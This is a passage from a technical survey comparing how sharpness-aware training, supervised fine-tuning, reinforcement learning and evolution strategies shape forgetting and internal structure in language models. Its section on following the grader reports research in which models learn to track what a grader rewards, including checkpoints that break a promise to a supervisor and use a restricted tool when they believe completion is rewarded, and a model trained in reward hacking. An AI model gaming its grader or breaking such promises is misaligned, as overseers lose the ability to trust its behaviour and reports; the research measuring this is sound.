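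The objection is weaker for forgetting, because later training changes the weights. A move of length 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by about 0.01 from $(1,1)$ and by about 0.046 from $(3,\tfrac13)$. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore forget different amounts if the fine-tuning optimizer takes steps of the same length in both. This may be why Andriushchenko and colleagues found little relation between adaptive sharpness and test error, while Watts and colleagues found a relation between curvature and forgetting.

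Rescaling makes it harder to explain why one model is more robust than another. A SAM model might have lower curvature only because its weights have a different scale, in which case simply multiplying another model's weights could provide the same benefit. Some of the main measurements change when one layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down by the same factor, while others do not.

| Measurement | Does this rescaling change it? |
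|---|---|
| Largest curvature, or curvature along the fine-tuning direction | Yes |
| Forgetting after fine-tuning with steps of a fixed size | It can |
| Adaptive sharpness | No |
| Damage from noise proportional to each layer's weights | No |
| Damage from rounding with a separate scale for each row of weights | No |
| Stable rank of a weight matrix | No |
| Sparsity of activations, or the number of dimensions they use | No |

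The noise test is especially useful for judging SAM because Watts and colleagues made the noise in each layer proportional to the size of that layer's weights. The SAM models still lost less than the AdamW models, so the overall scale of the layers cannot explain all of SAM's robustness. Finer changes in scale can still affect the test. In a ReLU network, for example, rescaling the connections of a single hidden unit can leave the function the same but change how the noise is distributed within a layer. Such changes can also alter the stable rank and the sparsity of activations.

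Even adaptive sharpness doesn't allow fair comparisons between optimizers. Čović and colleagues trained 64 image classifiers with each of three optimizers, Muon, Adam and SGD, at a constant learning rate. Among networks trained with the same optimizer, higher adaptive sharpness went with a larger gap between training and validation accuracy, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.69. Muon's average sharpness was 0.82, against 1.93 for Adam and 2.06 for SGD, but its gap was not correspondingly smaller. When the learning rate fell during training, as it does in most practical runs, Muon had the highest sharpness, and the correlation among networks trained with the same optimizer disappeared.

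## What reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning leave in a model

Pretraining for flatness, or fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer, can reduce forgetting without changing the fine-tuning examples. Where those examples come from also affects forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns from answers that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

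### How the two methods update a model

Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over a fixed collection of prompts and answers. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward $r(x,y)$ over answers sampled from the model. For a mathematics problem, the reward is often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training is on-policy if the answers come from the current model, and offline if they come from a fixed collection.

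Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models, repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same prompt, for example eight.
2. Give each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, $A_i=\dfrac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$, from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Change the weights in the direction $\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$, with a limit on how far one update can shift the probabilities.

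If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Some variants leave out the division by the standard deviation, and some add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO supplies only the gradient, so it still needs an optimizer, usually AdamW.

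The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning is mathematically a special case of reinforcement learning. Its update matches the one reinforcement learning would make if the reference answer had a reward of $1/\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving that answer, and every other answer had a reward of zero. A reference answer that the model would give once in a thousand attempts would therefore have a reward of 1,000. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward of 1 would rarely sample that answer and would give it no extra weight when it did.

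### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning make a model forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

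Reinforcement learning used a reward of 0 or 1 and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The SFT answers came from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and the team kept only correct ones. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics. Using a larger model did not prevent this, since SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Both methods used AdamW with overlapping ranges of learning rates, so the optimizer is an unlikely cause of the difference.

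To find out what forgetting depends on, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough that they could repeat the training hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only on the digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. The table gives the $R^2$ of a quadratic fit between each measure and forgetting of the clothing task, where 1 is a perfect fit.

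| Measure of change from the base model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights, scaled by the old task's sensitivity to each | 0.58 |
| Change in the activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of the absolute changes in the weights | 0.34 |

The KL divergence between two distributions over answers is $\text{KL}(p\Vert q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. It is zero if they are equal, and it generally changes if $p$ and $q$ are swapped. SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, so networks with the same KL(base‖trained) forgot about equally regardless of training method. This measure is convenient because it requires only prompts from the new task. For the language models its $R^2$ was 0.71, so other causes could explain more of the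 variation, though the team attributes the scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

A correlation alone would not show that KL matters, but two further experiments changed the training answers while keeping SFT's objective. In the digit task, SFT on the correct labels closest to the base network's own preferences caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. These results suggest that the difference in forgetting comes from the distribution of training answers.

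The team then separated on-policy sampling from another feature of GRPO, which is that it also learns from wrong answers. On the chemistry task, they compared four objectives:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Offline | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO, which contrasts correct and wrong answers from other models, behaved like SFT. This comparison is evidence against the proposal Lai and colleagues had made in 2025 that learning from wrong answers explains reinforcement learning's advantage. But it covers only one task and leaves out methods that keep sampling new answers but train on slightly outdated ones.

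### The nearest correct solution

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training tends to find the solution nearest the starting model. Suppose a base model answers a prompt with A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. If we sample from the model and discard every A, the remaining answers are B two thirds of the time and C one third. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL(trained‖base):

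$$\tfrac23\log\frac{2/3}{0.2}+\tfrac13\log\frac{1/3}{0.1}=\log\frac{1}{0.3}\approx1.20\text{ nats}.$$

A model that learns to imitate a teacher who always answers C moves $\log\frac{1}{0.1}\approx2.30$ nats. With a teacher who always answers B, it moves 1.61 nats, and with a teacher who mixes B and C two to one, it reaches the nearest solution. SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to move a model far, because the distance depends on the teacher.

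The smallest possible distance between the base model and a model that always answers correctly is the negative logarithm of the probability that the base model was already right. If the base model was right only 1% of the time, that distance is 4.6 nats. On-policy training therefore can't stay close to the base model on a task that the base model almost never solves.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeatedly sampling answers from the model, dropping the wrong ones and fitting the model to the rest converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL(trained‖base). The forgetting result, however, uses the opposite direction, KL(base‖trained). In the example, that divergence is infinite for every perfect solution, because the base model sometimes answers A and the trained model never does. To compare the two directions, we can let the trained model answer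 A with a probability of 1%.

| Model with 99% accuracy | A, B, C | KL(trained‖base) | KL(base‖trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest solution | 0.01, 0.66, 0.33 | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| Small policy-gradient steps | 0.01, 0.925, 0.065 | 1.35 | 2.71 |
| Imitation of C | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 2.16 | 3.34 |

Both directions rank these models in the same order. The rankings can differ in other cases, so the theorem doesn't prove that reinforcement learning minimizes the quantity that best predicts forgetting.

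The middle row shows a second gap between theorem and practice. The theorem requires each round to fit the remaining answers exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Ordinary training takes a small step and samples again. Suppose the model keeps one adjustable score $z_y$ per answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The average policy-gradient step then changes the scores in proportion to

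$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. B and C earn the same reward, but B starts out twice as likely, so its score rises twice as fast. This makes B even more likely relative to C, and the odds grow from 2:1 to 5:1 at 90% accuracy and 14:1 at 99%. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of this process but not its path.

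In this example, policy-gradient training overshoots the nearest solution but stays much closer to the base model than imitation of C does. A similar overshoot may be one reason SFT on the calculated labels forgot less than reinforcement learning in the digit task. Real networks also break the theorem's condition on the set of distributions the model can represent, because their answers share weights.

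### Loss of answer diversity

Reinforcement learning can also nearly eliminate a correct answer, as it does with C, even though C earns full reward. Researchers often measure this kind of loss with pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts solves a problem. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers can raise pass@1 but lower pass@K for larger K.

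For example, a model that solves each of two problems on 30% of attempts has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, its pass@1 rises to 50% and its pass@10 falls to 50%.

In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) identified another mechanism that narrows the distribution. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a feature vector, which represents the text so far, by an output matrix. An update to that matrix that raises a token's score in one context also raises it in every context with a similar feature vector. The average cosine similarity between feature vectors from different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction, so rewarding a token strengthens it in many contexts.

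The model mostly samples tokens it already prefers, so rewarded updates tend to make it more confident. In Tomihari's experiments, the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell during reinforcement learning. The proof covers only the part of the update that passes directly through the output matrix. Changes to the feature vectors can have different effects, so outputs may not become less diverse in every context.

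Both explanations involve the objective and the on-policy data together. The objective does not reward finding a second way to solve a problem, and on-policy sampling gives common answers more chances to be reinforced. SFT on a fixed dataset that contains several solutions keeps training the model on the rare ones. Some proposed remedies change the objective to reward success over several attempts. Others are applied before reinforcement learning. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), for example, chooses more varied worked solutions for an initial SFT stage.

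### New and lost features inside the model

The KL results concern a model's outputs. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for corresponding differences in its activations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

To compare each trained model with its base, they used a sparse crosscoder. This is a separate network that learns to reconstruct both models' activations from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature $k$ has one vector $w_k^{\text{base}}$ for the base model and another, $w_k^{\text{tuned}}$, for the trained model. Their relative sizes give a score,

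$$\frac{\lVert w_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert w_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert w_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}.$$

A score near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A score near 1 means training added it, and a score near 0 means training removed it.

Most features had scores near 0.5 after either method. SFT also produced many features with scores above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, while reinforcement learning produced few at either end. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and reinforcement learning models together showed the same pattern, which also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the 50 most distinctive SFT features were in place after a fifth of the training and stayed there, whereas the top 50 under reinforcement learning changed almost completely between checkpoints until near the end.

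The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B had similar accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, with 69.2% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 71.4% after reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the base model scored 77.6%, the reinforcement learning model 76.1% and the SFT model only 30.1%. The drop may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, and Shenfeld and colleagues warn that such problems can lower benchmark scores without a real loss of ability. They therefore compared how models represented paragraphs from Wikipedia. On a similarity scale where 1 means that the relations between neighboring texts are unchanged, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 against its base model, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

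We can't tell from the feature study which part of the learning algorithm caused the difference. Both methods used the same problems, but SFT trained on another model's worked solutions with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, while GRPO trained on the model's own solutions with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The fifty-fold difference in learning rate alone could have caused many of the new features. Ren and colleagues, also in 2026, found that whether SFT generalizes depends on the optimization, the data and the model, which is a reason not to treat the SFT result as a fixed consequence of the objective. A better test would run SFT at several learning rates on solutions sampled from the base model.

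Shi and colleagues also tested whether particular features cause reinforcement learning's better performance on other tasks. From five question-answering benchmarks, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They then selected features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on these questions in all five benchmarks, which left 50 features for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the reinforcement learning models fail on 14 to 46% of the questions, and raising them in the base models made those models answer 13 to 56% correctly. Changing the same features also affected results on two benchmarks not used to select them.

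These interventions show that the features influence answers, but the choice of questions exaggerates their importance. The reinforcement learning model had answered every selected question correctly and the base model had answered them all wrongly, so any disturbance could only lower the first model's score and raise the second's. On a question with four options, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option gives the right answer a third of the time, and the gains for the 4-billion-parameter model were between 21 and 38%. Disturbing randomly chosen features by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

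Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model's internals selectively. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracked the regions that concepts occupy in a model's activations. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, a few concepts became more concentrated at particular layers and most barely moved. The study has no matched SFT model for comparison.

An earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights is less secure. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern in their own models to bfloat16, a number format so coarse that a weight near 1 can move only in steps of about 0.008, and smaller updates are lost to rounding. When they trained in a more precise format, performance was the same but the changes were no longer sparse.

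### Learning to follow the grader

Reinforcement learning can also leave a model with a property that ordinary performance tests don't reveal. A model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader (the program or model that assigns rewards) will accept. Both kinds of model earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior.

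Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it expects the grader to notice. The model is reward-seeking even though it behaves as the designers wanted.

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles and papers in which the grader prefers one programming style and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If $f$ is the style and $\neg f$ its opposite, the grader gap is

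$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers }f,\ \text{other prefers }\neg f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers }\neg f,\ \text{other prefers }f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority. Reversing the documents helps to cancel any effect of merely mentioning a style more often.

The team applied the test to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap rose from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, so a general increase in obedience to the documents doesn't explain the trend.

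*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on these experiments, reports the figures for an honesty test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
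|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A single honesty test could therefore make either checkpoint look more honest. Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone.

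To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested models whose tendencies they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points on one programming style, against 33 for the ordinary version. They also used SFT to create three models, one favoring users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the test identified the favored authority each time. SFT can therefore produce a model that follows the grader if its examples demonstrate doing so. In the o3 run, the tendency grew during reinforcement learning itself.

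The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference from o3 may be due to the amount or variety of training, or to other differences between the models.

A reward could spread such a habit without anyone intending it. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50%. If we keep only the successful answers and fit the model to them, the share with grader reasoning rises to $0.06/0.51\approx11.8\%$. Each further round multiplies the odds of grader reasoning by 1.2, so the share reaches about 81% after 20 rounds if the success rates stay the same.

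Training on more varied tasks can strengthen this effect, because a habit of working out what the grader checks may help on all of them, while a trick for one kind of task helps only on that kind. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate even when it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. The required diversity follows roughly a power law in the initial rarity.

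Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to let researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and the team checked it in experiments on different models and training pipelines. In the toy model, reward-seeking spreads because of the reward and the range of training tasks. On-policy sampling also contributes, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a habit the model already shows in some of its answers. The o3 experiments fit this account but don't isolate the effect of the objective, because they include no supervised fine-tuning run of similar length and no change of optimizer.

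## What evolution strategies leave in a network

Evolution strategies (ES) sample different sets of weights and move toward those that earned more reward, without computing a gradient through the network, whereas GRPO samples different answers from one set of weights. Researchers first studied the properties this training produces in small networks that control simulated robots, and since 2025 they have also studied them in language models.

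### The algorithm and its objective

Let $R(\theta)$ be the reward that a network with weights $\theta$ earns on the training tasks. One common form of ES repeats four steps:

1. Draw $N$ random vectors $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N$, each with one independent standard normal entry per weight.
2. Measure the reward $R_i$ of each perturbed network $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation.
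3. Subtract the mean of the $N$ rewards from each one and divide by their standard deviation, which gives a score $z_i$.
4. Change the weights to $\theta+\dfrac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i z_i\epsilon_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size.

If two perturbed networks earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, their scores are $+1$ and $-1$, and the step is $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2)$. The weights move toward the better perturbation and away from the worse one.

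Apart from the scaling in step 3, the average step follows the gradient of

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_\epsilon\,[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)],$$

which is the average reward over a cloud of networks centered on $\theta$. If $\sigma$ is small, this is approximately

$$J(\theta)\approx R(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2R}{\partial\theta_i^2}.$$

At a peak of the reward, the second derivatives are negative, so the average reward over nearby points is lower than the peak, and the difference is largest for sharp peaks. Sharpness-aware minimization also favors flat regions, but it optimizes performance at the worst nearby point, while ES optimizes the average over nearby points.

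For example, suppose a network has one weight and its reward has two bell-shaped peaks, one with height 10 and width 0.05, the other with height 8 and width 0.3. Averaging over noise with $\sigma=0.1$ lowers them to about 4.5 and 7.6, so the broad peak becomes the higher one. With $\sigma=0.01$, the heights are about 9.8 and 8.0, so the narrow peak is still higher.

### When the average helps and when it misleads

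*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequences by comparing ES with finite differences on artificial reward landscapes with two weights. Finite differences estimate the ordinary gradient from tiny changes to each weight.

The Donut landscape is a round hill with a small hole at the top, where the reward drops to zero. With $\sigma=0.16$, ES moved the center of its cloud into the hole, because most of the cloud then lay on the high ring around the hole. The average reward was high, but the network at the center, the one people normally keep, had the lowest reward. With $\sigma=0.04$, the cloud moved far enough to one side that its tail avoided the hole. With $\sigma=0.002$, it settled at the edge of the hole, much as finite differences did.

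In the Narrowing Path landscape, the reward rises along a path that becomes steadily thinner. Finite differences followed the path to the end, but ES with $\sigma=0.12$ stopped partway, because further along too many of its perturbed samples would have landed outside the path. ES is therefore worse here for finding the single best network, though its solution might be preferable if noise in the weights is expected.

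A wide cloud can also help ES find better solutions. In a landscape where a strip of zero reward separates the start from a higher region, ES with $\sigma=0.18$ crossed the strip because part of its cloud already reached the other side. When nothing lay beyond the edge, ES stayed where it was. Finite differences with enough momentum also crossed the strip, but they ran off the edge when nothing lay beyond it.

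### Robustness in simulated walkers

Lehman and colleagues then looked for the same preference in a network of about 167,000 weights that makes a simulated humanoid walk. They trained ten networks to a reward of about 6,000 with each of three methods: ES, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method), and a genetic algorithm. Like ES, the genetic algorithm changes weights at random, but it keeps the networks that score best, regardless of how well their neighbors score.

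To measure robustness, the team added random noise with $\sigma=0.02$ to each network 1,000 times and averaged each perturbed network's reward over 100 trials. They then divided the median of these averages by the original network's reward. ES networks kept significantly more of their reward than networks trained with TRPO or the genetic algorithm ($p<0.01$). TRPO's networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even though TRPO never perturbs weights at random.

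This is a matched comparison, so better walking can't explain the difference. The genetic algorithm's results also show that random changes to the weights are not enough to produce robustness. But the genetic algorithm is an imperfect control, because large mutations made its training unstable and the team had to use noise about nine times smaller than in ES. The test applied the same amount of noise to every network, which would have disturbed networks with larger weights less, relative to their size. Differences in scale might therefore account for part of the result, as in the rescaling objection to sharpness.

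### The finite-difference objection

ES may still be just a way to estimate the ordinary gradient. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, proved that the two methods become equivalent as the number of weights grows. Their version of finite differences uses random directions:

$$\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert}\cdot\frac{R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)-R(\theta)}{\sigma\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert}.$$

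With $d$ weights, the length $\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert$ is almost exactly $\sqrt d$. For the walkers this is about 409, with a typical deviation of 0.7, so dividing by the length is nearly the same as dividing by a constant. Subtracting $R(\theta)$ doesn't change the average direction either, because the random vectors average to zero. The result is therefore proportional to the ES step.

The proof compares ES with finite differences that use equally large perturbations, whereas Lehman and colleagues compared ES with finite differences that use tiny ones. Raisbeck and colleagues point out that the estimate ES shares with finite differences matches the ordinary gradient only if $\sigma$ is small. The value of $\sigma$ was not small for the walkers, since networks trained with the other methods lost much of their reward under noise of that size. The proof therefore shows that finite differences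 with large perturbations should also favor robust networks, and it does not contradict the measured difference between ES and TRPO.

In high dimensions, nearly all perturbed networks lie in a thin shell at distance $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the center, rather than in a cloud that includes points near the center. For a language model with 4 billion weights and $\sigma=0.0015$, that distance is about 95.

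### From walkers to language models

Earlier work had used ES on networks with up to a few million weights, typically with populations of 10,000 or more. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. They saved memory by storing each perturbation's random seed instead of the perturbation itself. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target, as in $100\times(6+3)+50=950$.

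On this task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 37.3% accuracy with ES and 14.8% with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same ES implementation but reports 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO was ahead in seven of the paper's eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. Which method learns better seems to depend on the implementation and tuning, but their similar accuracy in that paper makes it possible to compare what they leave in the network.

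Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, made this comparison on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. They trained it on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and reading comprehension, with 200 examples per task. When they trained a separate model for each task, 100 steps of ES gave an accuracy of 75.1% on Countdown, against 74.5% for GRPO. The accuracies were 72.4% against 68.8% on mathematics, 68.1% against 74.9% on chemistry, and 87.2% against 86.6% on reading comprehension. ES used about 3.7 times as much compute as GRPO. They also trained one model on all four tasks in sequence, and compared the changes from the original model.

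| Measurement | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the total weight change, after one task and after four | 87.3 and 173.0 | 1.00 and 1.84 |
| Share of weights that changed by at most 0.00001 | 2 to 4% | 88% |
| Average stable rank of the change in a weight matrix | 1,078 to 1,100 | 60 to 103 |
| KL shift on other tasks, relative to the shift on the task in training | 0.53 ± 0.41 | 0.23 ± 0.11 |
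| Change on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Change on IFEval, a test of following instructions | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

The weight changes differ far more than the behavior does. The KL figures vary widely between the three runs of each method, and a different method does better on each of the two general benchmarks.

The count of near-zero changes exaggerates the contrast because it uses one fixed threshold for changes of very different sizes. If GRPO's total change had been spread over all the weights in a bell curve, the changes to about 47% of them would have fallen under the threshold. Rounding may have added more near-zero changes, as it did in the models of Shenfeld and colleagues. But ES also changed the model in many more directions than GRPO did, as measured by stable rank, which does not depend on the size of the change.

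### The random-walk formula

Hoy and colleagues explain the size of the change by asking what ES does when the reward is the same everywhere. The scores $z_i$ then reflect only chance, and each step adds random vectors with random signs and sizes. The squares of the scores sum to $N$, so one step changes each weight by a random amount with variance

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\sum_i z_i^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{N}.$$

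Steps are independent, so variances add up over $T$ steps and $d$ weights:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2dT}{N}.$$

For Qwen3-4B, $\alpha=0.00075$, $N=30$ and $d\approx4.02$ billion. Each step therefore adds about 75.4 to the squared length, and 100 steps give a predicted length of $\sqrt{7542}\approx86.8$. This prediction uses no values fitted to the measured drift.

| Total ES steps | Predicted length | Measured length |
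|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 |

In longer runs on one task, the squared length grew 3.6% less than predicted in Qwen and 2.4% more than predicted in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The large weight matrices followed the formula closely, but the few scaling weights in the normalization layers did not. Under GRPO, the change leveled off after about 50 steps.

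The model can still learn because its useful movement always goes in the same direction. If the reward has a constant slope, the average ES step points uphill and has a length of at most $\alpha$. Over 100 steps, this adds up to at most 0.075, out of a total movement of 87. Random movement along the uphill direction mostly cancels out, leaving only about 0.0014, so the signal dominates in that direction. Noise still makes up most of the total movement because it is spread across 4 billion directions, which also explains why the changes from ES and GRPO are nearly perpendicular.

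The drift therefore comes from estimating the objective with few samples, not from the objective itself. A population of about 226,000 would reduce the predicted length after 100 steps to 1, GRPO's value. The original ES experiments on walkers used 10,000 trials per step on a network with 24,000 times fewer weights, so the effect would have been easy to miss.

### The line between the two solutions

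Two trained networks can lie in separate low regions of the loss, with a barrier of poor performance between them. To look for one, Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the ES and GRPO models,

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{ES}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{GRPO}},$$

and tested the mixtures at $\lambda=0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75. On every task, accuracy stayed near or above the straight line between the two end points, so they found no barrier.

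This is less surprising than the distance of 173 suggests. The GRPO model lies within 2 of the original weights, so the line from the ES model to the GRPO model runs almost straight back to those weights. Moving along it mostly removes the random drift, which had little effect on the tasks. The result supports the random-walk explanation, but it doesn't show that the two models behave alike on other inputs.

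The team also moved the original model along each method's direction of change. Accuracy on the new task rose within a very short distance along GRPO's direction, then fell soon after the trained model's position. It rose slowly over a much longer distance along the ES direction. For the same distance moved, GRPO's direction reduced performance on general benchmarks more than the ES direction, which did about as much damage as a random one.

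In the approximation $\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\kappa$ for forgetting, ES has a large distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ and a low curvature $\kappa$. A change 87 times as long causes the same forgetting if the curvature along it is about 7,600 times lower. We therefore can't predict how much a model will forget from the length of the change alone.

### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi and colleagues argue that large, dense weight changes make ES forget. They used ES to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown examples and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when they trained with GRPO. After 500 steps, the ES weight change was about a thousand times as long as GRPO's. The evidence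 that these changes cause forgetting is a correlation in one model with one older task, and they note that a larger population would reduce the randomness.

Hoy and colleagues found that forgetting depended on the length of training. With 300 ES steps per task, Qwen3-4B lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks, but with 100 steps it was fairly stable. Even then, its Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.9% after three further tasks, and the Llama model's fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. Neither model lost Countdown accuracy with GRPO.

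Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, conclude that large weight changes need not cause forgetting, and that overfitting to a small training set better explains the earlier results. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on harder mathematics problems. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet average accuracy on five other tasks changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points in the three GSM8K models.

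Their experiments show the first point but not the second. Ba and colleagues used more data than Hoy and colleagues and a step size one third as large. By the random-walk formula, the smaller step size meant that each step added about a tenth as much squared drift per weight. Either the extra data or the smaller steps could have protected the older abilities.

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown and tested it on six other tasks. They changed the population but kept the training set at 200 examples.

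| Population | Gain on Countdown | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 points | −5.2 ± 4.7 points |
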